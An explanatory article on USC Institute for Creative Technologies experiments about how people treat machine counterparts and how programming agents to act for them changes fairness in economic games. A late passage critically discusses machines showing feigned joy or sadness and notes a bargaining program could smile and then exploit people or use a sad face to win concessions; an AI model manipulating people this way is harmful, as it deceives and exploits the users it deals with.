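# USC Institute for Creative Technologies studies of human cooperation with and through machines

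## The researchers, their games and their experimental method

Celso de Melo, Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch ran the USC Institute for Creative Technologies studies of human cooperation with and through machines. In this series of psychological experiments, people played simple economic games for small sums of money. Some believed they were playing against a machine, and others gave a machine instructions and let it play for them. The researchers wanted to know whether either arrangement changes how fairly people treat one another. The central papers appeared between 2016 and 2019.

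The institute is part of the University of Southern California (USC) and is in Playa Vista, on the west side of Los Angeles. The US Army sponsors it. According to USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *About Us*, it dates from 1999 and is a University Affiliated Research Center, a university laboratory that maintains a strategic relationship with the Department of Defense. Its original purpose was to bring artificial intelligence and graphics researchers together with people from Hollywood and the games industry, largely for military training. USC Institute for Creative Technologies (2024) announced a new five-year Army contract worth $181.3 million.

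Gratch stayed at the institute throughout, and USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Senior Management* lists him as director of its research on virtual humans, computer characters that can hold a face-to-face conversation. Marsella was a research director there before moving to Northeastern University in Boston, according to Northeastern University's *Stacy Marsella*. De Melo earned his doctorate in computer science at USC, according to CSIAC's *Dr. Celso M. de Melo*, a biography on a Defense Department website. He worked at the institute when the team wrote its 2016 and 2017 papers, and by July 2018 he had moved to the US Army Research Laboratory. He may not have moved far, because the laboratory had chosen the institute's site for a West Coast branch of up to 70 researchers, according to USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Army's New Campus to House 70 Researchers* (2015).

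The National Science Foundation and the Air Force Office of Scientific Research paid for the experiments on machines that act for people. The Army sponsored the institute and later employed de Melo. The games have no military content.

The researchers study how people treat a machine when it is their counterpart, the other player in the game, and what people do when a machine plays on their behalf. People are generally less generous to machine counterparts than to human ones, a subject de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2016) examined in *People Dont Feel Guilty About Exploiting Machines*. The team also found that people became fairer and more cooperative when a machine played for them.

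The team calls a program that makes decisions for a particular person an agent representative, and calls telling it what to decide "programming". No one wrote any code; de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2018) explain in a short conference summary that they mean high-level instructions. The comparison group made each decision themselves as it came up, which the team calls direct interaction. The main journal article, *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2018), describes an experiment that could answer both questions at once. Some participants played directly and others through an agent, and within each group some faced a supposed person and others a supposed person's agent.

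### The games

A social dilemma is a situation in which each person gains by acting selfishly, but all are worse off if everyone does. For example, in a simple game that is not one of the team's own, four players each have 10 points and must either keep them or put them in a pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and splits it equally among all four, whether or not they gave. If everyone keeps their points, each ends with 10. If everyone gives, the pot of 40 becomes 80 and each ends with 20. If one player keeps while three give, the pot of 30 becomes 60 and each player gets 15, so the one who kept ends with 25.

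| Number of the other three players who give | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points for a player who keeps | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| Points for a player who gives | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |

Giving leaves the giver 5 points worse off in every column, so a selfish player keeps. Four selfish players then finish with half of what four givers would have had. Giving counts as cooperation here and keeping as defection. The prisoner's dilemma, the best-known game of this kind, has the same structure. De Melo's own example was military. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making* (2019) quotes him asking whether a reconnaissance drone should serve the immediate needs of its squad or the mission of the whole platoon. In the team's best-known paper, *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch,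 2019), participants faced a social dilemma about self-driving cars.

The earlier papers mostly used two games about dividing money, which measure fairness rather than cooperation in the strict sense. In the ultimatum game, a proposer receives a sum and offers part of it to a responder. If the responder accepts, both take their shares; otherwise, both get nothing. Proposers usually offer 40 to 50 percent, and responders usually refuse offers of around 20 percent. A responder who cared only about money would accept anything above zero, and a proposer who knew this would offer as little as possible.

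A generous offer in this game is hard to interpret, because a selfish proposer might make it too. In the first experiment of the journal article, a computer script played the responder. It accepted any offer of 10 or more out of 20 lottery tickets, accepted 8 or 9 three-quarters of the time, accepted 4 to 7 a quarter of the time, and refused anything lower. A proposer who offered 10 always kept 10. One who offered 8 kept 12 three-quarters of the time, or 9 on average, and one who offered 4 kept 4 on average. Participants did not know the script, but a selfish one who guessed roughly how it worked would have offered half.

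The impunity game has the same rules as the ultimatum game, except that the proposer keeps their own share even if the responder refuses. In earlier experiments, proposers offered less in the impunity game than in the ultimatum game, but still more than nothing, and fear of rejection cannot explain those offers. The team therefore ran both games. If acting through a machine raised offers only in the ultimatum game, participants might simply have become more cautious about rejection. If it raised offers in both, concern for fairness would be the better explanation. A responder who refuses a bad offer in the ultimatum game punishes the proposer, whereas one who refuses in the impunity game gives up a few tickets without affecting the proposer's share.

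The team counts people as fair if they follow a norm of equal division, both making even offers and refusing uneven ones. This definition is standard in behavioural economics, but it means that a responder who becomes "fairer" in the ultimatum game more often leaves both players with nothing.

The journal article also has a negotiation task that is closer to ordinary bargaining. The participant sold a consignment of mobile phones and negotiated the price, warranty and financing. Each issue had nine levels, and the best possible deal was worth 760 points. The buyer was a script that conceded very little. Its first offer gave the seller 30 points, and its sixth and last gave 140 by the payoff table. Participants who reached no agreement earned no lottery tickets.

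Social value orientation is a person's tendency to weigh other people's gains against their own. For their 2016 conference paper *Do As I Say, Not As I Do*, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch measured it with a six-item questionnaire before the games, and classed 60.3% of participants as cooperators and the rest as non-cooperators. This let them check whether a machine's presence affected the two groups differently.

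In ordinary play, a responder sees one offer and answers it. Under the strategy method, the responder says beforehand whether they would accept 0 tickets, 1 ticket, 2 tickets and so on up to 20, and the answer for the actual offer then takes effect. Economists like the method because it yields far more information per person. It also let this team check whether the machine itself changed people's choices, because filling in such a list is almost exactly what participants did when they programmed an agent to respond for them. If the list alone changes choices as much as programming does, the machine is not the cause. In their 2017 conference paper, *Increasing Fairness by Delegating Decisions to Autonomous Agents*, De Melo, Marsella and Gratch made a similar check by having some participants give the list to another person, who would supposedly act for them.

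### The usual procedure and its limits

The experiments in the 2016 and 2017 papers and in the journal article followed much the same procedure. The team recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and took only those with a 95% approval rate on past work. Each participant received $2 and a chance at a $30 lottery, with better results in the game earning more tickets. Samples ranged from 96 to 300 people per experiment. The 2016 paper and the first experiment of the journal article look like the same study, because they have identical designs, samples of 194 and 197 people with nearly identical age profiles, and the same average ultimatum offer of 8.27 tickets. They should probably count as one independent confirmation.

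In the two division games, participants read the instructions, passed a quiz on them and played a practice round. Then they waited 30 to 45 seconds while their computer appeared to connect to a server that would match them with other players. Everyone actually played against a script, which the experimenters described to some participants as another person and to others as an agent working for another person. When the script played the proposer, it always offered 2 or 3 tickets out of 20. Participants played one round of each game, supposedly against a different counterpart each time, and the experimenters told them about the deception afterwards. Participants were anonymous to the experimenters as well as to their supposed counterparts.

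Participants who acted through an agent gave it instructions before play began. Proposers entered the one offer the agent was to make, while responders told it how to answer each possible offer. In the negotiation task, participants responded to three sample offers for each of seven rounds, and the experimenters told them that the agent would use machine learning to work out the rest.

The scripts meant that every participant in an experiment met the same behaviour, so a difference between groups cannot come from one group having had kinder or tougher opponents. Anonymity and single rounds also remove the obvious selfish reasons for being nice, such as protecting a reputation or hoping for a favour in return.

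Because participants had no real counterpart, these experiments can show what people choose at the first move but not what a real counterpart would do next, or whether fairness survives once someone takes advantage of it. There is also some doubt about whether participants believed what they were told. The 2016 and 2017 papers report that participants correctly recalled whether they had played directly or through a representative, and the 2016 paper reports the same for the kind of counterpart they faced. But participants could have remembered what the experimenter said without believing it, and regular users of Mechanical Turk may have met fictitious partners before.

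The stakes were small, though the team mentions an unpublished comparison in which people divided money the same way whether the reward was a lottery or direct payment. A more serious limitation is that the agents in the division games had almost no autonomy and did exactly what their owners specified. The team left the study of agents with any discretion to future work.

Another weakness of experiments with machine counterparts is that participants may wonder who gets the machine's winnings. Von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, reviewed the instructions of more than 160 studies and found that they differed drastically on this point. In their own experiment with 1,198 people, participants treated a machine considerably better when they knew that a human would receive its earnings. The experiments on agent representatives are less prone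 to this problem than most, because participants were told that the agent was acting for another participant. Results are harder to compare across experiments in which the machine seems to play for itself.

### Two rival predictions

There were decent reasons to expect that people would behave worse through a machine. Psychologists had found that people are less fair to those who seem distant socially, physically or in time. In a well-known set of experiments, Hoffman, McCabe and Smith showed that people gave much less when neither the recipient nor the experimenter could identify them. Studies of human go-betweens also suggested that distance makes selfishness easier. Bazerman and colleagues, for instance, found that consumers are less angry about a steep rise in a drug's price when the company acts through an intermediary. A machine adds distance between people, so its owner should feel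 freer to be selfish. Grosz and colleagues had reported that people programmed agents to bargain harder than they did in person, although other researchers had found no difference between people and the agents they designed.

The opposite prediction is based on the fact that people who program a machine decide in advance. Someone facing a single offer can react to that offer alone, but someone filling in a list needs a rule that makes sense across all the entries, and a social norm such as equal division is the easiest to use. Research on the strategy method gave this some support. Güth and Tietz found that proposers made more even offers when they considered all the options beforehand, and a meta-analysis by Oosterbeek and colleagues linked the method to higher offers and more refusals of unfair ones. However, Brandts and Charness found no effect in the prisoner's dilemma or in chicken,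 a game in which each player does best by holding firm while the other gives way, but both suffer if neither gives way. The supporting evidence therefore came mainly from games about dividing money, and the one result from a true social dilemma showed no effect. The argument also fits responders better than proposers, who had no list to fill in.

The team's reasons for the second prediction changed between 2016 and the journal article. In 2016 de Melo and colleagues argued mainly that an agent is a lasting representation of its owner's values and may deal with many people, so owners would want it to make a good impression. They also drew on construal level theory, according to which people think more abstractly about distant things, and abstract thinking favours principle over short-term gain. This implies that distance makes people fairer, the opposite of the first prediction. In the journal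 article they base the second prediction on the strategy method and reject reputation as an explanation, because participants were anonymous and met each counterpart at most once.

The papers present neither of the two predictions as more likely. But in *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019), a USC Institute for Creative Technologies press release for the study with self-driving cars, Gratch said that earlier work on human intermediaries had led the team to expect more selfishness from people with AI representatives, and that the findings surprised them. By then the team had been publishing results that contradicted this expectation for almost three years, so the surprise presumably goes back to the first experiments.

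## How people treat machine partners, and what emotional expressions change

An older theory in this field, proposed by Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, is that when a machine has human-like features, such as a voice or a face, people automatically apply the rules they use with other people. De Melo and Terada (2019) describe some of the evidence in *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion*. In one experiment, participants thought a computer was more competent on the subject of "love and relationships" if it had a female voice. In another, participants trusted a computer more if its virtual face was of their own race. Taken strictly, the theory implies that a machine with a face should do as well as a person in an economic game.

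Using brain scans, Gallagher and colleagues found that a region people use to work out what others are thinking became active when participants played rock-paper-scissors against a person, but not against a machine. However, participants knew the rule the machine followed, so they had little to work out anyway. Other teams found a similar pattern in the prisoner's dilemma.

Games can test the theory more directly if the counterpart behaves identically throughout and only the participants' beliefs about it differ. *Social Categorization and Cooperation between Humans and Computers* (de Melo, Carnevale and Gratch, 2014) reports four such experiments. The first used the dictator game, in which one player receives 20 lottery tickets and decides how many to give the other. Forty-seven people each played with a supposed participant and with a computer algorithm. On average, they gave the supposed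 participant 32.6% of the tickets and the computer 15.4%.

That gap is probably too large, because each participant met both counterparts and could guess what the experimenters were comparing. In the second experiment, 184 people at USC's business school each met only one, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 5. The counterparts in this experiment also had virtual faces. Participants gave 23.3% to a face of their own ethnicity and 12.8% to a face of another, so sharing the participant's ethnicity made about twice as much difference as being human.

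De Melo and colleagues conclude that people see humans as members of their own group and computers as outsiders, but that sharing another group, such as ethnicity, can make up for this. In their third experiment, 116 people could keep their tickets, invest them in their team of three or invest them in the full group of six. They favoured their team over the full group, except when their teammates were computers and the outsiders were supposedly human. In the fourth, with 47 people, participants favoured computer teammates of their own ethnicity over human outsiders of a different ethnicity.

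The evidence that memberships simply add up is thin, though. If they did, favouritism in the third experiment should have been strongest when teammates were human and outsiders were computers. The bias in that case was 7.8 percentage points, compared with 12.6 when everyone was supposedly human.

### Guilt and envy

Group membership may explain who receives less, but not why people hold back from exploiting humans. De Melo and Gratch studied emotion as a possible explanation in *People show envy, not guilt, when making decisions with machines* (2015), and the team continued this work in a 2016 paper on exploiting machines. De Melo and colleagues found that people felt less guilt (discomfort at having treated someone badly) toward machines than toward humans, but just as much envy (discomfort at being worse off than someone else).

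These emotions affect different decisions in the ultimatum game. Guilt restrains a proposer from keeping most of the money, so proposers who felt less guilt offered machines less. Envy gives a responder a reason to refuse a bad offer, and responders refused unfair offers from machines as often as from people. People therefore do not just become coldly rational around machines, since purely rational responders would have accepted those offers.

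Independent evidence supports the finding on guilt better than the finding on envy. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) also found that people felt guilty when they exploited humans but not when they exploited AI agents. Sanfey and colleagues had found that unfair ultimatum offers produced more activity in the anterior insula, a brain region associated with negative emotion, when they came from humans than when they came from computers. That result fits poorly with people feeling equal envy toward humans and machines, although insula activity is not a specific measure of envy.

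The guilt may be missing because people doubt that a machine can mind being treated badly. Psychologists distinguish experience, the ability to feel, from agency, the ability to act and take responsibility. In *Perception of Experience Influences Altruism and Perception of Agency Influences Trust*, Oudah, Makovi and colleagues paired people with bots in a dictator game and in a trust game, where a player gains by relying on the other to return a favour. As the title indicates, people's generosity depended on whether the bot seemed able to feel, and their trust depended on whether it seemed able to act responsibly. Lee, Lucas and Gratch found that these perceptions affect negotiation differently from dictator and ultimatum games, so the explanation may not apply to more complex exchanges.

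### How an expression changes a decision

The team thinks emotional expressions change how people treat a machine mainly by giving them information about what the other player wants, rather than by making the machine seem able to feel. In 2014, de Melo, Carnevale and colleagues set out a theory of this process, which they call reverse appraisal, in *Reading People's Minds from Emotion Expressions in Interdependent Decision Making*.

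According to appraisal theories, people's emotions depend on how they judge an event against their goals. Someone who gets what they wanted feels joy, and someone who gets a bad result through their own fault feels regret. An observer who sees both the event and the emotion can therefore infer the person's state of mind.

If both players have just cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and the counterpart smiles, the observer infers that the counterpart likes this outcome and will probably cooperate again. Cooperating in the next round then looks fairly safe. If the counterpart smiles after defecting against a cooperating partner, the smile suggests that it enjoys taking advantage, which gives the observer good reason to defect. Regret has the opposite effects. It resembles an apology after the counterpart has exploited its partner, but after mutual cooperation it suggests that the counterpart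 wishes it had defected.

*A Bayesian Model of Mind Reading from Decisions and Emotions* models this kind of inference mathematically. An observer estimates a counterpart's social value orientation from its moves and expressions. In an invented example, the observer thinks a counterpart that has just exploited them is equally likely to be cooperative or competitive. A competitive counterpart would smile at this point 80% of the time, and a cooperative one 10% of the time. If the counterpart smiles, the probability that it is competitive rises from 50% to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or about 89%.

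In the first of the five experiments in the 2014 paper, 40 people at USC played 25 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a virtual character named Ethan. Ethan defected in the first round and then played tit-for-tat, copying the participant's previous move. The cooperative version of Ethan showed joy after mutual cooperation and regret after exploiting the participant. The competitive version showed regret after mutual cooperation and joy after exploiting the participant. Participants cooperated in 44.6% of rounds with the cooperative version and 23.8% with the competitive one.

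If smiles worked only by spreading a good mood, they should have helped in both versions. De Melo and colleagues do not rule out that this contagion operates alongside the inference, but their second experiment suggests that a face is not necessary. They asked participants to imagine a first round with Ethan, and in some cases replaced Ethan's expression with a sentence. "I like this outcome" stood for joy, and "I do not like this outcome and I blame myself for it" for regret. The sentences changed expectations of Ethan's future cooperation as much as the faces did. The other three experiments supported the idea that expressions change these expectations by changing beliefs about how the counterpart views the outcome.

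These findings don't show whether a machine's expressions can make up for its being a machine, because that requires a comparison with partners presented as human. The 2019 study by de Melo and Terada, who is based at Gifu University in Japan, made that comparison with 468 people from the United States and 477 from Japan. Each played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, supposedly with either another participant or an autonomous machine. The counterpart's face was typical of one country or the other, and its expressions were cooperative, competitive or neutral throughout. Every counterpart followed the same tit-for-tat script.

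When the face came from the other culture, participants cooperated in 41.2% of rounds with humans and 34.5% with machines. The difference held for neutral and competitive expressions but was not statistically significant for cooperative ones. When the face matched the participant's own culture, participants cooperated about equally with humans and machines. The results were similar in both countries.

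Cooperation depended more on a partner's emotional expressions than on whether the partner was human. When partners had faces from the other culture, the cooperation rate was 45.4% with cooperative expressions, 38.6% with neutral ones and 29.3% with competitive ones. Only the difference between cooperative and competitive expressions was statistically reliable, so the study supports avoiding a hostile expression more strongly than adding a friendly one to a blank face. The benefit of a shared culture is also ambiguous. When faces were neutral, participants tended to cooperate less with humans of their own culture than with foreigners, which narrowed the gap between humans and machines by lowering cooperation with humans. De Melo and Terada suggest that people may have overcompensated with foreigners to avoid seeming prejudiced.

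The two researchers then examined how expressions combine with different strategies. According to the U.S. Army's *Future autonomous machines may build trust through emotion* (2020), they found that expressions influence people only when the counterpart's actions leave its intentions unclear. People ignored or even mistrusted the expressions of a very competitive counterpart. The earlier experiments used tit-for-tat with an opening defection, which is fairly ambiguous, so expressions probably had a good chance of influencing people.

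*Do Emotional Expressions Impact Cooperation?* (Gratch, 2025) describes a computer model of cooperation in whole populations rather than pairs. Gratch and his colleagues based it on indirect reciprocity, in which individuals help those who have a reputation for helping others. Each simulated player always cooperated, always defected, or acted on its partner's reputation, and each had either a cooperative or a competitive pattern of expressions. In such models, one accidental defection can ruin a cooperator's reputation and lead others to defect in turn. When observers also took expressions into account, a cooperator who showed regret was less likely to suffer for an accident, and cooperation stayed high. Because the researchers built this way of judging others into the model, the results show that it could sustain cooperation, but not that people use it.

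### The machine penalty in other laboratories

People cooperate less when they believe their counterpart is a machine, a drop researchers now call the machine penalty. One possible explanation is that people expect a machine to be selfish, so they protect themselves. Karpus and colleagues tested this by asking participants to predict their counterpart's choice as well as make their own. They told participants that the AI was being developed to reason like a human, which was true because it imitated the choices people made in each game.

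In their trust game, the first player could end the game with 30 points each or leave the decision to the second player. The second player could then choose 70 points each, or take 100 and leave the first with nothing. In the stag hunt, another of the games, a player who expects cooperation earns most by cooperating too, so there is no temptation to exploit a partner. Cooperation is still risky, because a cooperator whose partner defects gets nothing.

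| Game in Karpus and colleagues | Expected a human to cooperate | Expected an AI to cooperate | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 56% | 55% | 74% | 78% |
| Trust, second player | 79% | 83% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 59% | 52% | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 67% | 70% | 69% | 56% |
| Stag hunt | 78% | 79% | 86% | 80% |

Participants' expectations of humans and AI did not differ significantly in any game. Their behaviour towards the two differed significantly only where they could profit from the other player's cooperation. The difference was largest for second players in the trust game, who knew that the AI had already cooperated. The stag hunt result also counts against the explanation that participants simply wanted to beat the machine, because defecting there would have put them ahead of a cooperative AI, though with a lower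 payoff than cooperating.

These findings fit the guilt explanation well, but they cast some doubt on the idea that expressions can solve the problem. Reverse appraisal works by changing what people expect the counterpart to do next. Participants in these games already expected the AI to cooperate, and many took advantage of it. A reassuring smile may therefore help mainly in repeated games, where someone who exploits a willing partner risks losing its cooperation later.

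Another possibility is that people give machines less because no one benefits from the gift. Von Schenk and colleagues varied who received the machine's winnings. The sharing rate was 29.9% toward another human and about 24% toward a machine whose winnings went to its programmer or to another participant. It fell to 13.4% when the machine kept its winnings and to 9.4% when nobody received them. Having a human beneficiary thus removed more than 60% of the gap in sharing rates between a human and a machine that kept its winnings.

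This affects how much the team's first dictator experiment can show, because the experimenters told participants that no one would get the prize if a computer won the lottery. Giving tickets to the computer therefore wasted them, so keeping them is hardly evidence of prejudice. Researchers told participants nothing about the machine's earnings in 132 of the 160 studies that von Schenk and colleagues reviewed. In an experiment by von Schenk's team, people who received no such information shared about as little as those who knew that the machine kept the money. However, who benefits does not explain the whole gap. Some of it remained even when a person received the winnings, and de Melo and colleagues found lower offers to agents that represented other people.

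Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025), in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, tried to remove the penalty without changing the machine. Nearly 2,000 people in groups of four decided over 20 rounds how many tokens to put into a common pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and shared out equally. All the players were human, but some believed their three partners were machines. In the basic game, those participants contributed between 2.4 and 4.0 fewer tokens per round than the others. The penalty persisted when players could pay only to reward one another or only to punish one another. When both options were available, the estimate ranged from 1.5 tokens in favour of machines to 2.3 against them, which is consistent with no penalty.

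Players hardly ever used punishment, so its effect probably came from the threat. With rewards alone, people who believed they were playing with machines tended to contribute less after receiving two or three rewards, as if to see how little they could get away with. This pattern disappeared when punishment was also possible. Makovi and colleagues stress that they arrived at this explanation after seeing the data. The gap also closed partly because combining rewards and punishment had no additional effect on groups who believed their partners were human.

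In the newest of these studies, *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026), 1,152 people played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, each with a new partner, after an exchange of messages. Some partners were human and others were agents that ran on large language models. The researchers designed each agent to be selfish, cooperative or fair. A fair agent was meant to balance the common interest against its own, with a slight preference for its own. Participants knew when their partner was a machine. They cooperated with fair agents about as often as with humans, but significantly less often with selfish or cooperative agents.

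The cooperative agents almost always cooperated, and people took advantage of them. Their failure is consistent with the results from the trust game. Fair agents sometimes broke their promises, but even they did not end unequal treatment. Participants reached more agreements to cooperate with fair agents than with humans, then broke those agreements more often. The totals were equal both because the machines bargained better and because of how people treated them. Makovi and colleagues avoided this difficulty by having humans play every part.

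Wang and colleagues write that emotional expressions and human-like faces have had little effect on the penalty, and Makovi and colleagues are similarly doubtful about humanising machines. Differences in method may partly explain the contrast with the 2019 experiment, in which the faces reacted to each outcome. A robot with a permanently pleasant face gives no clue to its goals. But the 2019 evidence is modest, because the claim that cooperative expressions removed the penalty rests on finding no significant difference among about 135 people.

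### Expressions without feelings

The machines in these experiments displayed joy and regret that they presumably did not feel, which raises the question of whether this is a legitimate way to win cooperation. Makovi and colleagues object to the related practices of giving robots feminine features, which can exploit and reinforce gender stereotypes, and letting machines pass as human, which conflicts with the transparency that many codes of AI ethics require. Neither objection applies to a smile from a machine that everyone knows is a machine.

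Gratch comes closer to addressing the problem when he discusses "cheap talk", the use of insincere expressions to deceive. His model suggests that widespread use of such expressions would eventually undermine cooperation. If an expression is honest when it matches the sender's intentions, a machine without feelings could still be honest. Its smile after mutual cooperation would be honest if its designers had built it to seek that outcome and keep cooperating.

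The team's own experiments did not meet this standard. Counterparts with friendly and hostile faces followed the same tit-for-tat script, so participants could not use the expressions to predict the next move, but the expressions still changed how much they cooperated. This did participants little harm, because tit-for-tat rewards people who cooperate. But a company could use the same effect in a bargaining program that smiles and then takes advantage of people. Expressions that appeal to sympathy are harder to defend even when the machine keeps its promises. If people are more generous to bots that seem able to feel, as Oudah and colleagues found, a sad face can win concessions by making people believe they have hurt someone.

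## What people choose when they program an agent to act for them

In the experiments described so far, the machine was the participant's counterpart. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch also studied machines that acted for the participant, first in four bargaining experiments and later in five experiments about self-driving cars. In all four bargaining experiments, they found that people who programmed an agent chose differently from people who played for themselves. The journal article on the bargaining experiments came out online in 2017 and in print in 2018.

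| Experiment | Measure | Through an agent | Directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: proposers, 197 people | Average offer out of 20 tickets | 7.22 | 6.39 |
| 2: responders, 198 people | Unfair offers accepted | 39% | 62% |
| 3: responders, 300 people | Unfair offers accepted | 45% | 60% |
| 4: sellers of phones, 96 people | Reached an agreement | 23% | 44% |

The figures for the first three experiments average the ultimatum game and the impunity game, because every participant played one round of each.

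### Larger offers

The difference in Experiment 1 is small. Participants with an agent offered 0.83 more tickets, about 4% of the total they had to divide. If programming an agent had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur about 4% of the time (p = .043).

Fair offers also earned proposers the most against the scripted responder in the ultimatum game. Raising an offer from 7 tickets to 8 made the most difference, increasing what the proposer kept from an average of 3.25 tickets to 9. The average ultimatum offer was 8.27, so many participants were probably choosing in the range where offering one more ticket could gain them several. Someone who thought a little harder about their earnings while programming an agent might therefore have offered more.

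The impunity game removes the fear of rejection, since the proposer keeps their share even if the offer is rejected. Participants still offered an average of 5.34 tickets there. The 2016 conference paper, probably on the same experiment, reports no significant difference between the two games in the effect of programming an agent (p = .489). A sample of under 200 could easily have missed a modest difference, but if fear of rejection were the only cause, programming would have had no effect in the impunity game.

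The same paper compares people by social value orientation. Cooperators offered 8.01 tickets on average and non-cooperators 5.41, a gap more than three times as large as the one between offers made through agents and offers made directly. The effect of programming an agent did not differ reliably between the two groups.

Participants offered fewer tickets to agents representing other people (6.34) than to supposed humans (7.27, p = .024). A person who sends an agent therefore tends to give more and receive less, a double disadvantage that de Melo and colleagues acknowledge. They prefer to see it as an opportunity for designers to remind people of the human behind the agent while keeping the fairness people show when they program one.

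The two effects are almost the same size, though. If they simply add up, a person using an agent to deal with another person's agent would offer about 0.1 tickets less than one person offers another directly. In 2016 the team suggested that interaction between agents could make society fairer. By these numbers, the gain appears only when an agent deals with a human. At the same point in its argument, the journal article refers to interaction "between agents and humans" instead.

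### More refusals

The 2016 paper proposed that programming an agent makes people fairer rather than more generous, and predicted that responders with agents would refuse unfair offers more often. Experiment 2 confirmed the prediction. Participants who had programmed an agent accepted the scripted offers of 2 or 3 tickets less often than those who had not, by 23 percentage points (p < .001). This is statistically the strongest of the team's bargaining results on fairness. It made no difference whether the offer supposedly came from a human or a human's agent.

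Responders gave up 2 or 3 tickets each time they refused, so refusing was not selfish in any ordinary sense. In the ultimatum game, the proposer also lost 17 or 18 tickets.

Participants also answered eight questions about how distant they felt from their counterpart, such as whether they would accept this person as a neighbour. Those who programmed an agent averaged 3.20 on a seven-point scale, against 2.70 for those who played directly. De Melo and colleagues take this to mean that programming made counterparts seem more distant. If so, distance and fairness rose together, which counts against the theory that distance makes people selfish.

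The scores are hard to interpret, however, because seven of the eight questions asked about closeness and the article does not mention reversing the answers. A high score may therefore mean closeness rather than distance, which would reverse the finding. If it does mean distance, participants felt rather close to an anonymous stranger who had offered them almost nothing. Either way, the scores for human and agent counterparts hardly differed (2.89 and 2.97), so they do not support the team's view that people offer agents less because agents seem more distant. These participants were responders, though, and the lower offers came from proposers.

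Experiment 3 tested whether the agent was necessary for the effect. A third group of responders used the strategy method. They filled in the same list of answers but played for themselves, and their instructions asked them to report their decisions in advance rather than customise an agent. They accepted 46% of unfair offers, compared with 45% in the group with agents, and both groups differed reliably from direct interaction (p = .018 in each case). With about 100 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a difference of around ten percentage points between the strategy-method and agent groups. Still, most of the effect evidently occurs without a machine. In a summary of the four experiments, de Melo and colleagues attribute the effect to deciding in advance.

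People who decide ahead of time might refuse more low offers because they do not expect to lose tickets by refusing, rather than because they care more about fairness. A responder who fills in a list does not know which offer will come, and refusing 2 tickets loses nothing unless a proposer offers 2. Most proposers offer far more. A responder who plays directly sees the offer of 2 tickets and will certainly lose them by refusing. Experiment 3 cannot rule out this explanation, because responders who fill in the list are equally unlikely to lose tickets by refusing low offers, with or without an agent.

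### Fairness or hard bargaining

Experiment 4 was the negotiation over mobile phones. For each round, sellers with agents answered three sample offers, one each from a stingy, a moderate and a generous buyer. The stingy buyer's sample offers for the first six rounds were identical to those the script later made, so the team could compare how the two groups responded to the same offers.

Sellers with agents reached fewer agreements than direct sellers (p = .036) and ended with higher demands, averaging 484 points out of a possible 760 compared with 307. They had lowered their demands by only 80 points since the first round, while direct sellers had lowered theirs by 266. Adding these concessions back gives similar opening demands of about 564 and 572, so the final gap evidently arose because direct sellers conceded more.

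De Melo and colleagues treat holding out against an unfair buyer as concern for fairness. But the sellers did not know what the deal was worth to the buyer, so they could not tell what an equal division would be. A seller who still asks for 484 points in the last round may be defending a norm or may just want more. Participants also could not have known that holding out would be unprofitable. It was, because the buyer never offered more than 140 points and a seller without an agreement earned no tickets.

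The programming screen may also have encouraged sellers who used an agent to wait. It showed them a generous buyer whose offers climbed to 470 points. Direct sellers never saw this buyer. Sellers programming an agent were also asked for instructions for "round 7 or beyond", although the negotiation always ended after round 6. A seller who told the agent to hold firm for six rounds and settle in the seventh would have earned nothing. These features could explain some of the difference in agreements even if programming an agent did not change what people valued.

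De Melo and colleagues interpret an earlier finding by Grosz and colleagues, that people bargain harder through agents, in two ways. They first cite it as evidence that programming an agent may make people less fair, and then as a precedent for Experiment 4, where they treat tougher demands as a sign of fairness. Sellers' responses to a generous buyer would better test whether they are being fair or just tough. A seller who cares about fairness should accept a balanced deal through an agent at least as readily as in person, while one who is simply tougher should keep pushing for more. Participants in Experiment 4 wrote instructions for generous offers, but the article doesn't report the results for them.

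Other earlier work is harder to reconcile with the team's findings. Elmalech, Sarne and Agmon found that people who programmed agents made choices closer to those of a rational player in game theory. In the ultimatum game, such a player makes tiny offers and accepts anything above zero, the opposite of what de Melo and colleagues observed. Azaria, Richardson and Rosenfeld used a game in which players could trust a partner and take revenge if the partner let them down. Programming made no difference to trust and slightly increased revenge. De Melo and colleagues caution that agents in that experiment met only other agents, and humans only other humans. Still, as in their own results, programming had a clearer effect on how people responded to bad treatment than on how well they treated others.

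### The self-driving cars

The team's 2019 *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* study of self-driving cars is important to the case that people become more considerate when they program a machine, because it used a social dilemma, where nobody can reject an offer. The USC Institute for Creative Technologies says 1,225 volunteers took part across five experiments.

Participants travelled in simulated cars in groups of four. Whenever the car stopped, each player chose between running the air conditioning for comfort and leaving it off to save energy. According to Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?*, the players made this choice ten times, simultaneously and without communicating. Half the participants decided at each stop, while the rest programmed their cars in advance.

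In the first experiment, with 96 Americans recruited online, participants who programmed their cars were significantly more likely to leave the air conditioning off. Social value orientation did not change this effect, according to Cosmos' *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition*. The first bargaining experiment also found no statistically reliable difference in the effect of programming between cooperators and non-cooperators.

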